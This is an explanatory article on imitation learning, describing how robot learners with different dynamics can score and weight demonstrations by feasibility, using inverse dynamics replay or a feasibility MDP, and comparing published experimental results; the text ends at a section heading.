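# Scoring and weighting demonstrations by whether a learner with different dynamics can reproduce them

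## Why some demonstrations cannot be copied, and when scoring them is worthwhile

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which an agent, usually a robot or a simulated character, learns a skill from recorded examples, called demonstrations, so that nobody has to program the behaviour by hand or design a reward for it. The demonstrator is the person or machine that produced the demonstrations, and the learner is the agent that trains on them. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) describes the most direct arrangement, in which the two share a body because a person steers the robot with a joystick and the robot later trains on its own recorded movements. However, much of the data that people would like to use comes from human hands or from robots of a different build, and it includes motions the learner could never perform. The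 methods covered here estimate which motions those are and adjust how much each demonstration counts in training.

In *Learning Feasibility to Imitate Demonstrators with Different Dynamics* (Cao, Hao and colleagues, 2021), a robot arm with seven joints demonstrates how to put a book on a shelf. The nearest part of the shelf is full, so the arm has to move the book to the empty part without touching the other books. The seven-joint arm can move freely in space, and its demonstrations include routes over the books and routes around them. The learner is an arm with only three working joints, which can move only within a single plane. It can reproduce the routes over the books but not the routes around them, because those leave the plane. When Cao and colleagues ran this task on a real arm, the training set had 43 demonstrations from the seven-joint version and 5 from the three-joint version.

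The difficulty is older than these methods. Dautenhahn and Nehaniv (2002), in *The Correspondence Problem*, observed that any talk of imitation presupposes a mapping between two bodies. The mapping is obvious between animals of one species, where left arm corresponds to left arm, but finding one between unlike bodies is what roboticists call the correspondence problem. Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn, in *Solving the Correspondence Problem Between Dissimilarly Embodied Robotic Arms*, illustrate it with a chess knight that imitates a queen. The knight can reach the queen's final square in a series of hops, but it cannot cross the same squares as the queen and no others. Work on correspondence looks for the best available translation, whereas scoring is motivated by the suspicion that some demonstrations have none. Cao and Sadigh (2021) made this point against the earlier approaches in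 *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics*.

### From demonstrations to a policy

The learner's situation is usually described as a Markov decision process (MDP), written $\langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, p, \mathcal{R}, \rho_0, \gamma \rangle$. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states, such as the possible positions of the gripper and the book. $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions, here motor commands. The dynamics $p(s' \mid s, a)$ give the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The two arms face the same shelf, but they have different $\mathcal{A}$ and $p$ because their bodies differ. $\mathcal{R}$ is the reward, $\rho_0$ is the distribution of starting states, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$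 assigns a probability to each action in each state. Running it produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in one attempt. An optimal policy is one whose trajectories earn the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to get a policy from demonstrations. It treats them as a list of states with the correct action beside each, and fits the policy by ordinary supervised learning. With $M$ recorded pairs $(s_j, a_j)$, training minimises

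$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell\big(a_j, f(s_j, \theta)\big),$$

where $f$ is the output of a policy with parameters $\theta$ and $\ell$ measures the error, typically the squared distance between the two actions. Cloning has a well-known weakness. A small error carries the arm into a position that no demonstration covers, where the next error is likely to be larger. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, blame this compounding of errors for cloning's appetite for data. The three-joint arm faces a blunter obstacle: each recorded action holds commands for seven joints, and it has three.

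Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour scores higher than the alternatives, then trains a policy on that reward by trial and error. *Metric-Based Imitation Learning Between Two Dissimilar Anthropomorphic Robotic Arms* (2020) notes that this implicitly resolves the correspondence problem, because the learner finds its own actions, but requires a lot of computation. The inferred reward is also ambiguous, since many reward functions can explain the same policy, as Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning from Observation*, a survey of imitation without recorded actions. For example, a reward for getting the book into the gap and a reward for steering it around the stack could both fit the seven-joint arm's recordings, but only the first would help an arm that cannot go around.

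Ho and Ermon's own method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), skips the explicit reward function. Its target is the occupancy measure, which is the distribution of state-action pairs that a policy meets as it runs. A classifier, the discriminator, trains to separate the learner's pairs from the demonstrated ones, while the policy trains to make them inseparable. Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*, adapted this to recordings without actions. Their method, GAIfO, gives the discriminator $D$ pairs of consecutive states, so that in the common notation $D$ maximises

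$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}\big[\log D(s,s')\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\log\big(1 - D(s,s')\big)\big].$$

A fully trained $D$ equals $\mu^E/(\mu^E + \mu^\pi)$, where $\mu^E$ and $\mu^\pi$ are the frequencies of the transition in the demonstrations and in the learner's behaviour. If a transition is four times as common in the demonstrations as in the learner's behaviour, $D = 0.8$. With $\log D - \log(1-D)$, a standard choice of reward, the policy then receives $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ for making that transition. Once the transition is equally common in both, $D$ falls to 0.5 and the reward to zero.

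Torabi and colleagues drop the actions because, they argue, imitation should reproduce the demonstrator's effect on the world, whatever commands produce it. Matching only the states visited, without their order, loses too much. In an example from Burnwal and colleagues, a demonstrator runs clockwise around a circle and a learner runs anticlockwise, so they visit the same states but behave differently.

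Matching transitions has its own drawback, because it assumes that the learner can make them. The three-joint arm never produces a transition that leaves its plane, so $\mu^\pi$ stays at zero there and training cannot close the gap with the demonstrations. Since $D$ is a neural network whose output varies smoothly, possible transitions near the impossible ones will tend to earn reward too, and the policy drifts towards them. In the shelf task, this drift is towards the books, and Cao and colleagues warn that an arm that follows such a route as far as it can may hit the stack.

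Two groups have measured the harm from training on demonstrations the learner cannot reproduce. Cao and colleagues trained a simulated three-link swimmer on demonstrations that came mostly from bodies unlike its own. The demonstrations had an average return of 106, but GAIL reached 31, and SAIL, which holds the learner more strictly to the demonstrated sequence of states, reached 0.6. Takebayashi, Perantoni and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch*, where a simulated point must travel eight metres to a goal. Half of the demonstrations broke the point's speed limit, and with plain GAIfO the point reached the goal in 15% of trials.

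Still, infeasible data does not always ruin training. *AMP* (2021), a method for animating simulated characters from clips of human motion, uses the same kind of discriminator. *AMP* notes that a character may be unable to reproduce a human's transitions perfectly, yet it produced a wide range of behaviours. The difference is probably one of degree, since a character built roughly like a person can come close to each human transition, while the planar arm cannot follow the route around the books at all.

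### What "feasible" means

A state transition $(s_t, s_{t+1})$ is feasible for the learner if and only if

$$\exists\, a \in \mathcal{A}: \quad p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a) > 0,$$

that is, if at least one of the learner's actions can produce it. Where the dynamics are deterministic, the probability has to be 1. A trajectory is feasible when all its transitions are, so one impossible step in a hundred is enough to make the whole infeasible.

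For the point, you can check by hand whether a step is feasible. Its action is a velocity, and in the speed test the limit along the direction of travel was 3.9 metres per second, so a step that needs 4.0 is infeasible. The slow and fast demonstrations in that test followed almost the same path, so feasibility depends on the timing of a demonstration as well as its shape.

For a real robot, nobody knows $p$ exactly. Even with a simulator, as Cao and Sadigh note, one would have to search a large space of actions for every transition. The methods therefore estimate feasibility, either by having the learner try to reproduce the demonstration or by comparing the demonstration with what the learner has already done. The definition is also too permissive when the dynamics are noisy. If random disturbances follow a bell curve, every next state has non-zero density, so every transition counts as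 feasible. For random dynamics, Cao and colleagues instead measure how far, on average, the learner lands from the demonstrated next state.

$p$ also includes the surroundings, so a movement through empty air becomes infeasible when someone puts a book in the way. Takebayashi and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate mainly captures the limits of the body, and that terrain, obstacles and contact would need separate treatment.

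This work makes two assumptions. One is that demonstrator and learner share the state space $\mathcal{S}$, though their actions and dynamics may differ. Otherwise the learner's $p$ would not apply to a demonstrated transition, and the distance between a demonstrated state and a reached one would have no meaning. Whether the assumption holds depends on how the designer describes the state. A seven-joint arm and a three-joint arm can share a state space if the state is the gripper's position, but not if it is the joint angles. In the robot experiment, Cao and colleagues trained a model of the state transitions and then computed the joint commands from the changes in the gripper's position.

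The other assumption is that the reward depends only on states, $\mathcal{R}(s, s')$, and is the same for both agents. A transition that is good when the demonstrator makes it is then equally good when the learner does. A reward that charged for motor effort would break this, since the same route costs different bodies different effort. The formula by which Cao and colleagues judged the shelving arm meets the condition:

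$$r = -n - 10{,}000\,h + 5{,}000\,g,$$

where $n$ is the number of steps, $h$ is 1 if the arm hits anything, and $g$ is 1 if the book reaches the gap. A clean route of 200 steps would earn 4,800. The same route with a collision would earn −5,200, whichever arm performed it. The formula served for evaluation only, and the imitating arm did not train on it.

### Why a yes-or-no test is too coarse

A perfect inverse dynamics model would return the learner's action for every feasible transition and "none" for every other. Cao and Sadigh argue against using even this model as a filter, because it would treat trajectories the learner could almost follow the same as those it could not follow at all. For example, if the seven-joint arm carries the book over the stack but wobbles a centimetre out of the plane, the definition makes this route as infeasible as one around the books, yet the three-joint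 arm could learn nearly everything it needs from it. Such near misses are normal when states are continuous. Hardly any recording of another body will satisfy the definition exactly, so a strict filter could empty the dataset.

A demonstration is *feasible* if the learner can reproduce it exactly, such as a route over the stack that stays in the plane. It is *nearly feasible* if the learner can follow it closely but not exactly, like the route with the wobble, and *impossible* if the learner cannot even approach it, like the route around the books. A demonstration is *feasible but hard* if the learner's body permits it but the current policy cannot yet manage it, as with the route over the stack in the first hours of training. Unlike the other categories, hardness depends on the policy, so more training can remove it.

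Early in training, a hard demonstration and an impossible one look much the same, since the learner fails at both. Takebayashi and colleagues use a score that rises as the learner's experience comes to cover a transition, and their results with the speed limit illustrate the problem. The average score of the feasible demonstrations rose from 0.14 after 100 rounds of training to 0.92 after 3,000, while that of the infeasible ones rose from 0.02 to 0.14. A filter with a threshold of 0.5, applied at round 100, would have discarded most of the usable data.

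### Feasible is not the same as good

Feasibility concerns what the learner can do. Optimality concerns how well a demonstration accomplishes the task, whoever performs it. The two vary independently, as the shelf shows:

| | Good at the task | Poor at the task |
|---|---|---|
| **Feasible for the three-joint arm** | Lifts the book over the stack and into the gap | Lifts the book over the stack, wanders, and stops short of the gap |
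| **Infeasible for the three-joint arm** | Swings the book quickly around the stack and into the gap | Swings around the stack and knocks a book over |

Ranking demonstrations by return alone can therefore pick out the wrong ones. Cao and Sadigh describe three cars that must drive around an obstacle to a goal. One can turn freely, one can turn only through right angles, and one cannot turn. The freely turning car has the best route, but neither of the others can drive it. Returns also mislead when starting points differ, because a car that starts next to the goal scores higher than one that starts far away, though the learner needs demonstrations from both starting points.

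Cao and Sadigh conclude that a learner benefits from a trajectory if and only if neither its feasibility nor its optimality is low. This is a sensible rule for whole trajectories but too strong as a general claim, because the quick swing around the stack still shows where the book should end up.

### When scoring is worth the trouble

Scoring helps only when a dataset mixes useful demonstrations with unhelpful ones. Cao and colleagues explicitly assume that the useful demonstrations would be enough to learn from once identified. They also built their datasets so that imitating every demonstration would fail. For the swimmer, 100 demonstrations came from two bodies similar to the learner's and 1,000 from two dissimilar bodies, so about one in eleven was useful. Such mixtures can show that a score works, but not how often real datasets have this makeup. Scoring also doesn't remove all the harm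 from unhelpful demonstrations. As Cao and colleagues added more demonstrations from the dissimilar bodies, the returns of every method fell, including their own.

The other requirement is access to the learner, through a simulator, the robot itself, or recordings of its movements. Scoring does not need the demonstrator's environment, which is much of its appeal when the data comes from people or from a machine that is no longer available. But Cao and Sadigh list the need for the learner's environment as a limitation of their method, since some projects do not have it.

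Weighting cannot help if none of the demonstrations are feasible or close to it. Both of these methods turn scores into sampling probabilities that sum to one, so the least bad demonstrations would dominate training even if they were still very bad. Weighting also helps little when every demonstration is feasible. If the three-joint arm were to teach the seven-joint arm, every demonstration would pass and the scores would barely differ, but the seven-joint arm would learn the three-joint arm's more limited movements. Cao and colleagues say that their method does not solve this problem of a demonstrator that is more restricted than the learner.

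Finally, scoring requires a common description of states. In an example from Burnwal and colleagues, a wheeled robot learns from a legged one, and some translation between the two is needed before anyone can judge whether the wheeled robot could make a given transition. With human demonstrators, the need for translation depends largely on how the motion is recorded. *Hand2Robot* (2026), a system for teaching household robots from first-person recordings of people, has to translate the grasps of a hand into those of a gripper. Takebayashi and colleagues recorded people with a device that captures quantities a four-legged robot shares, such as position on the floor and pitch, so they could weight those demonstrations by feasibility directly. Translation does not replace a feasibility score. When Cao and colleagues gave their swimmer data to a method that learns a mapping between bodies, the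 resulting policy had a return of 5, against 31 for GAIL with no mapping. The mapping method was at a disadvantage because it normally learns from random movements of both bodies, and here it had only the demonstrations for one of them. But many of those demonstrations also had no counterpart in the other body.

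## Scoring a demonstration by trying to reproduce it

A direct way to test whether the learner can perform a demonstration is to have it try and measure how far it ends up from the recorded states. Whatever the learner does is feasible by definition, so a small gap is good evidence that the demonstration is feasible or close to it. A large gap is weaker evidence of infeasibility, because the attempt may have been poor.

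Two methods score demonstrations this way, and they differ in how the learner picks its actions. Cao and Sadigh use an inverse dynamics model, which predicts the action that takes the learner from one state to another. In a follow-up, Cao and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train a policy that stays as close to the demonstrations as the learner's body allows.

### Replay with an inverse dynamics model

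Inverse dynamics models were in use before anyone scored feasibility with them. *Behavioral Cloning from Observation* (2018) trained one to guess the missing actions in recordings, so that behaviour cloning could run on them. Cao and Sadigh use the model to test demonstrations instead, in five steps:

1. Let the learner act at random in its simulator and record what happens. Each step gives a triple $(s_t, a, s_{t+1})$, where $a$ is the action that produced the transition.
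2. Fit the model $f_{\mathrm{id}}$ to these triples, so that it predicts $a$ from the two states. The training loss is smooth L1, which squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size.
3. Place the learner in the first state of the demonstration, $s_0$. At every step, feed the model the learner's current state and the next demonstrated state, and execute the action it returns:

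$$s'_0 = s_0, \qquad a'_t = f_{\mathrm{id}}(s'_{t-1}, s_t), \qquad s'_t \sim p(\cdot \mid s'_{t-1}, a'_t).$$

4. Measure the distance between each demonstrated state $s_t$ and the state $s'_t$ that the learner reached, and average over the demonstration. The result is $F$.
5. Convert $F$ into a score between 0 and 1 with two thresholds, $d_{\min}$ and $d_{\max}$:

$$w_f = \begin{cases} 1 & F < d_{\min} \\[2pt] 1 - \dfrac{F - d_{\min}}{d_{\max} - d_{\min}} & d_{\min} \le F \le d_{\max} \\[2pt] 0 & F > d_{\max} \end{cases}$$

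Suppose $d_{\min}$ is 0.05 and $d_{\max}$ is 0.25. A demonstration with $F = 0.04$ scores 1. One with $F = 0.10$ is a quarter of the way between the thresholds and scores 0.75, so a near miss like this keeps most of its influence. A demonstration with $F = 0.30$ scores 0.

The model has to return an action even when none would reproduce the transition, and Cao and Sadigh want the action that brings the learner closest. For example, if the seven-joint arm moves the book two centimetres forward and three sideways, the three-joint arm should still move two centimetres forward. However, the training data contains only transitions that the learner made, so it has no examples of the closest action for an impossible transition. Cao and Sadigh rely on the network to return similar actions for similar transitions, which is reasonable for a slight wobble out of the plane but much less so for a wide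 swing around the books.

### Compounding error

In step 3 the model receives the learner's actual state, not the demonstrated one. If the learner has drifted a little, the next action aims back at the demonstrated path, so the replay can correct small errors. This works only if the learner can make the jump back and the model's training data includes similar jumps. Otherwise the gap widens, the next pair of states is even less like the training data, and the model's prediction gets worse. This problem, called compounding error, also affects behaviour cloning.

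The effect of small action errors depends on whether the dynamics enlarge an existing gap between the learner and the demonstration. Suppose each predicted action adds a millimetre of error. If the errors only add up, the learner is at most 5 centimetres off after 50 steps. If every step also enlarges the existing gap by 10%, the learner is 1.6 centimetres off after 10 steps and 1.16 metres off after 50. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially in this way when a policy imitates an expert with continuous actions, even if both policies are simple. The theorem covers the worst case for imitating policies, and a replay that keeps aiming at the demonstrated states may do better. Still, a long demonstration can have a larger $F$ than a short one even when the long one is at least as feasible.

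The thresholds allow for this error. To set $d_{\min}$, Cao and Sadigh replay the learner's random trajectories, all of them feasible, and take the smallest distance. To set $d_{\max}$, they replay the same trajectories with a small disturbance, of size at most $\delta$, added to the state at every step, and take the largest distance. They rejected two simpler rules for $d_{\max}$. The largest distance among the demonstrations can be so large that impossible demonstrations get a positive score, and the largest distance among the undisturbed random trajectories can be so small that nearly feasible demonstrations get none.

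The choice of $\delta$ therefore determines how closely the learner must reproduce a demonstration for it to count as a near miss. Cao and Sadigh tuned $\delta$ on one task in each environment and used 0.0005 for a simulated swimmer, 0.001 in three other simulated environments and 0.1 for a robot arm. A wide range of values worked on the swimmer. When $\delta$ was too large, infeasible demonstrations began to receive positive scores.

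Since $d_{\min}$ is the smallest error that a feasible trajectory produced, almost every other feasible trajectory has a larger error and scores below 1. The thresholds keep feasible demonstrations from scoring 0 only if the model is about as accurate on the demonstrations as on random behaviour, which is doubtful. A walking robot that moves its joints at random mostly falls over, so its data will contain few examples of a steady stride. The error on a skilled, feasible walk could then exceed $d_{\max}$.

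Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Dynamics Imitation Learning from Multimodal Demonstrations*, found that models trained on random data fit demonstrations badly. They compared the original method with a version trained on data from a GAIL policy that had already tried to imitate the demonstrations. Cao and Sadigh had suggested a similar change to save computation. The tests used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and demonstrations from four sources. When all four contributed equally, the GAIL policy's data raised the final return from 1,547 to 2,287. When the two least suitable sources each contributed fifty times as many demonstrations as the others, the returns were 764 with random data and 671 with the GAIL policy's. Plain GAIL reached only 739 on that mixture, so its trajectories were probably no closer to the useful demonstrations than random ones.

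Researchers differ on how hard it is to learn a good inverse model. Burnwal and colleagues note that it takes many interactions with the environment, which can be risky on real hardware. Liu, Ling and colleagues (2019), in *State Alignment-based Imitation Learning*, think it is not so hard if the model covers only the agent's own body and is given a compact description of its state. Takebayashi and colleagues point out that contact and balance complicate any model of a whole body. These views are compatible if the difficulty depends on the body. Cao and Sadigh's experiments, which test feasibility together with task quality, involved no forces between the agent and other objects. An arm moving through free air is a favourable case for an inverse model.

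### Training a policy to follow the demonstrations

Cao and colleagues wanted a score that did not depend on the accuracy of an inverse model, so they built an auxiliary task called the feasibility MDP (f-MDP). It keeps the learner's states, actions and dynamics but replaces the reward. The learner gets no reward for shelving the book and is penalized according to its distance from the demonstrated states, so the best policy follows each demonstration as closely as the learner's dynamics allow.

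In the simplest version, the one-step f-MDP, the learner starts in a randomly drawn demonstrated state $s^d_t$, takes one action, and receives as its reward the negative distance between the state it reaches and $s^d_{t+1}$. This closely matches the definition of a feasible transition, and errors cannot compound because every attempt lasts one step. But the method requires putting the learner into every demonstrated state. Nobody can start the three-joint arm beside the stack of books, for example, because it cannot reach that point. The one-step version therefore fails on the demonstrations that the score is meant to identify.

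The trajectory f-MDP starts the learner only in the first state of a demonstration and lets it attempt the whole thing. At each step the reward is

$$R^f(s_t, a, s_{t+1}) = -f_{\mathrm{dis}}(s_{t+1}, s^d_{t+1}),$$

where $f_{\mathrm{dis}}$ is a distance between states. Cao and colleagues assume that the learner and all the demonstrators share the same starting states, so the learner can always begin. They train a separate policy for each demonstrator, using a standard reinforcement learning algorithm called trust region policy optimisation.

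This policy maximises its total reward, so it can deviate slightly from the demonstration now to avoid a large deviation later, as when a car with a wide turning circle begins a bend early. The inverse model cannot do this because it always aims at the next demonstrated state.

But starting from the first state brings back compounding error. Once the learner has left the path, later distances are large whether or not the corresponding transitions are feasible. Cao and colleagues therefore give all transitions in a demonstration the same score. *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (2026) instead scores each step, and rejects an episode only when the low-scoring steps go on for too long.

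### From distances to a score

After training, the policy attempts each demonstration $\xi$, and the score is

$$w(\xi) = \exp\!\left(\frac{R(\xi) - C}{\sigma}\right), \qquad R(\xi) = -\sum_{t=1}^{N} (\gamma^f)^t f_{\mathrm{dis}}(s_t, s^d_t).$$

$R(\xi)$ is the cumulative reward, which is 0 for a perfect copy and negative otherwise. $C$ shifts the scores, $\sigma$ controls how fast they fall, and $\gamma^f$ is a discount factor. Cao and colleagues usually set $C$ to the highest cumulative reward in the set.

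If three demonstrations have cumulative rewards of −0.2, −1.0 and −4.0, then $C = -0.2$, and with $\sigma = 1$ the scores are $e^{0} = 1$, $e^{-0.8} = 0.45$ and $e^{-3.8} = 0.02$. Raising $\sigma$ to 4 gives 1, 0.82 and 0.39, so even the worst demonstration keeps considerable influence. Lowering it to 0.2 gives 1, 0.02 and practically 0, which amounts to training on the best demonstration alone.

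The choice of $C$ means that the best demonstration always scores 1, even if none is feasible. If the three rewards were −10.2, −11.0 and −14.0, the scores would again be 1, 0.45 and 0.02, although the learner had failed badly at all three. The f-MDP score therefore ranks demonstrations only within one dataset. Checking whether the learner can reproduce any of them requires looking at $C$ itself, which will be close to 0 if it can. The inverse-model score, by contrast, can give every demonstration a 0 because its thresholds come from the learner's own trajectories.

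$C$ doesn't affect the subsequent training, because the factor $e^{-C/\sigma}$ cancels when the scores become sampling probabilities. It only keeps the scores in a range that a computer can handle and a person can read. The factor cancels only if all the demonstrators share one $C$. With a separate $C$ for each, the best attempt at copying even the least suitable demonstrator would score 1.

The discount has a larger effect. Without it, a long demonstration that the learner stops following early would get a very large penalty. So would every other infeasible demonstration, making it hard to tell slightly infeasible ones from severely infeasible ones. Cao and colleagues set $\gamma^f$ to 0.9 in all their experiments. They recommend a lower value for agents that move a long way in each step, since their errors grow faster.

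With a discount factor of 0.9, the first 20 steps of a long demonstration carry 88% of the total weight, and everything after step 60 carries 0.2%. If the seven-joint arm stayed in the plane for 60 steps and only then swung around the books, its route would score almost as well as a feasible one, because the infeasible part would carry so little weight. The discount thus reduces compounding error by giving almost no weight to most of a long demonstration, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that later steps may drop out altogether.

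The distance function matters too. In the swimmer task, adding up the absolute differences between states worked about as well as the usual straight-line distance. Cosine distance worked worse because it compares only the directions of the two state vectors, and the size of the values also matters in that task. The inverse-model score also depends on a distance between states, so if a state combines angles, positions and speeds, changing the units of one of them can change either score.

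### How well the f-MDP score worked

Cao and colleagues tested the score on four bodies in the physics simulator MuJoCo, and on a simulated and a real Panda robot arm. In each MuJoCo task, the learner and its four demonstrators had the same shape but differed in a physical property. The two demonstrators closest to the learner in that property supplied few demonstrations, and the other two supplied many.

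| Task | What varies | Learner | Closer demonstrators | More distant demonstrators | Demonstrations from each closer / more distant one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer (three links) | Limits of front and back joints | 100°, 10° | 100°, 12°; 100°, 20° | 100°, 100°; 10°, 100° | 50 / 500 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | Friction of the feet | 24.9 | 19.9; 9.9 | 0.9; 0.7 | 50 / 500 |
| HalfCheetah (front and back leg) | Fraction of normal force in front and back leg | 0.01, 1 | 0.05, 1; 0.5, 1 | 1, 0.5; 1, 0.05 | 25 / 500 |
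| Hopper (one leg) | Gravity | 15 | 20; 9.81 | 5; 2 | 50 / 500 |

After scoring, the learner trained with state-only GAIL on transitions drawn according to their scores. The comparisons were plain GAIL, SAIL (the method of Liu and colleagues) and GAIL with the inverse-model score. Each figure below is the average return over five training runs, with the standard deviation.

| | Swimmer | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
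|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GAIL | 31 ± 22 | 261 ± 6 | 2,444 ± 441 | 3,010 ± 362 |
| SAIL | 0.6 ± 4 | 19 ± 30 | −603 ± 390 | −7 ± 11 |
| Inverse-model score | 49 ± 39 | 227 ± 24 | 2,594 ± 509 | 1,916 ± 750 |
| f-MDP score | 75 ± 20 | 3,144 ± 24 | 2,831 ± 293 | 3,330 ± 115 |
| Average of the demonstrations | 106 | 3,098 | 3,229 | 3,460 |

The f-MDP score had the highest average on every body, but the evidence is much stronger for some bodies than for others. On Walker2d, the learner matched the demonstrators' return with this score and failed completely without it. The largest p-value against any rival there was about $3 \times 10^{-14}$. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the methods were equally good. On Hopper the largest was 0.026. On Swimmer and HalfCheetah it was 0.116 and 0.188, both against the inverse-model score, so five runs do not establish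 that the f-MDP score is better there. Cao and colleagues also tried other mixtures of demonstrators for two of the bodies, and the advantage was then clear on HalfCheetah ($p = 0.0037$) but not on Walker2d ($p = 0.297$). The f-MDP score convincingly beat its closest rival in three of the six MuJoCo arrangements.

The inverse-model score did worse than plain GAIL on Walker2d and much worse on Hopper. Plain GAIL reached 3,010 on Hopper, so the infeasible demonstrations had done little damage there, but the inaccurate score reduced the return by about a third. Walker2d and Hopper are the two bodies that have to balance on their feet, which fits the view that contact and balance make an inverse model hard to learn.

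The number of demonstrations mattered less than one might expect. With a fifth of the data, the f-MDP score still gave returns of 68 on Swimmer, 3,138 on Walker2d and 3,273 on Hopper. The inverse-model score's return on Swimmer fell to 23 with that much data, below plain GAIL's 40.

The results were clear in the shelf task with the arm. In the real version, the comparison with the inverse-model score again gave the largest p-values, about $2 \times 10^{-7}$ for the return and $4 \times 10^{-8}$ for the success rate, and the simulated results were just as strong. The success rates come from 100 trials. If the tests compare trials rather than separately trained policies, as seems likely, they show that one trained policy was better than the others but not how reliably training produces such a policy. Individual returns on the real arm also varied widely, with an average of 2,746 and a spread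 of ±2,712, which is understandable when a single collision subtracts 10,000 from the return.

### Why SAIL did worse than plain GAIL

Although Liu and colleagues designed SAIL for learners with different dynamics, it did worse in all four MuJoCo tasks than GAIL, which was not designed for them. Cao and colleagues attribute this to SAIL following the demonstrated states more strictly. SAIL trains a network on the demonstrations to predict the next state, uses an inverse dynamics model to find the action that should lead there, and penalises the policy for departing from that action. A separate reward encourages the learner to visit the same states as the demonstrator overall.

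This design suits the case Liu and colleagues had in mind, in which a slow robot imitates a fast one moving through a maze. The slow robot cannot copy the fast one's actions, but it can follow the same path. In their own tests on simulated ants and swimmers with altered weights or limbs, SAIL matched or beat every alternative.

Most of the demonstrations Cao and colleagues used come from dissimilar bodies, so the predicted next state usually suits a different body, and the penalty pulls the policy towards that state at every step. GAIL rewards only overall resemblance to the demonstrations, which leaves the policy some room to settle on transitions it can make. Cao and colleagues did not test this explanation separately, but it is consistent with how the two methods work.

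### What the extra training costs

The f-MDP adds a round of reinforcement learning before the imitation begins. In the MuJoCo tasks, this round took about $5 \times 10^5$ simulator steps, or 0.7% of the roughly $7 \times 10^7$ steps used for the imitation. If the $5 \times 10^5$ figure is for a single policy, four demonstrators would require $2 \times 10^6$ steps, still under 3%. Cao and colleagues attribute the small number of steps to the small number of starting states.

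The proportion was much higher for the arm, where the f-MDP took about 5,100 steps and the imitation about 25,600. Cao and colleagues call this negligible too, but it is a fifth of the imitation steps, and steps on a real robot are slow. The inverse-model score needs no reinforcement learning. Its main requirement is enough random data to cover the task, and the amount needed grows with the complexity of the environment.

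| | Inverse-model score | f-MDP score |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs | Random trajectories of the learner with their actions, and a simulator for the replay | A simulator or robot for reinforcement learning, and a record of who gave each demonstration |
| Main cost | Collecting the random data | Training one policy per demonstrator |
| Adding a demonstration | One replay | One attempt if the policy already covers its demonstrator; otherwise more training |
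| Meaning of the score | Closeness to what the learner can do, within a chosen tolerance | Rank within this dataset |
| Sign that it is failing | The learner's own skilled movements score low | Scores keep rising with more training, or demonstrations from the learner's own body score low |

For an arm moving in free space with a good simulator, the inverse-model score is simpler to use, and it also shows when no demonstration is usable. For walking or hopping robots, the evidence favours the f-MDP score, provided that each demonstration is labelled with its demonstrator. The same scores can help decide which demonstrator to ask for more data.

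### When the attempt fails for another reason

Under either score, a feasible demonstration can rate as poorly as an impossible one if the model or policy is poor. For instance, the inverse model may not have been trained on fast strides, or reinforcement learning may have stopped too early. The same ambiguity arises when a humanoid robot's controller fails to track a recorded motion. *Athena-WBC* (2026) separates physically infeasible clips from those that its controller could still learn.

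The f-MDP can also score a demonstration too low because its policy chooses each action from the current state alone, with no input identifying which demonstration to follow. Suppose one demonstrator sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, always from the same starting point. A single policy can follow only one route, or a compromise between them, so at least one route scores badly even if the learner could drive both.

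Qiu and colleagues raise this objection and add that the f-MDP is slow to train because the policy must get the early steps right before it can learn the later ones. Their mixtures had no record of who gave which demonstration, so they could not train one policy per demonstrator. On their HalfCheetah mixtures, the f-MDP score did far worse than plain GAIL. Zhangjie Cao is an author of this paper and of the two that introduced the scores, which makes a careless reimplementation less likely. The result also makes the small amount of training that Cao and colleagues reported less reassuring, because a policy can stop improving without being the best one.

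Searching for the feasible motion closest to a demonstration requires no learned model or policy. *ExoStart* (2025), which teaches a robot hand from recordings made with an exoskeleton, samples many short sequences of commands in a simulator, picks the one that stays closest to the recording, executes its first command and repeats. It does this to repair the recordings before training, but the remaining distance could serve as a feasibility score. The search can miss a good solution, so a large distance would not prove the motion impossible.

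The recording itself may also be wrong. In *Imitating What Works*, Zhai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) train a robot arm from videos of people. Their software tracks how an object moves in each video, and a simulated arm tries to move the object the same way, starting from eight different grasps. They discard the video only if all eight attempts fail. Trying several grasps is sensible because one awkward grip can make an easy motion impossible.

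With this filter and a tracker that has a 3D model of the object, success on the real arm rose from 6 to 16 out of 20 trials for picking and placing and from 16 to 20 for stirring. It hardly changed for pouring (12 to 13) and stayed at 12 for drawing. The filter removed only three to six of the 50 videos for each task, mainly because blur or a hand blocking the view had spoiled the tracking. The experiment therefore provides good evidence for replaying data before training on it, but little about motions the robot cannot perform.

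Filters of this kind are now used to prepare data from handheld grippers, which people use to record tasks without a robot. *Spatial-UMI-Dream* (2026) computes the joint angles that the robot would need, replays the motion in simulation, and discards the whole episode if the robot cannot execute it. It also discards episodes with unusually high speed, acceleration or jerk compared with the rest of the dataset. This rule is relative, like $C$ in the f-MDP score, so it can remove a fast motion that the robot could execute.

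*HiFi-UMI* (2026) also replays every recording on a simulated version of its robot, and 98% of them pass. Much of this high pass rate is probably because a handheld gripper already resembles the robot's own hand. On data like this, even a perfect feasibility score would remove only 2% of the recordings.

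## Scoring a demonstration against the learner's own experience

A learner that trains by trial and error produces thousands of transitions, all of them feasible, and demonstrated transitions that resemble them are probably feasible too. Scoring demonstrations by this resemblance requires neither an inverse dynamics model nor a policy that attempts each demonstration. But the learner's experience covers only what it has done so far, so a hard transition can score as low as an impossible one.

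### What a discriminator's output measures

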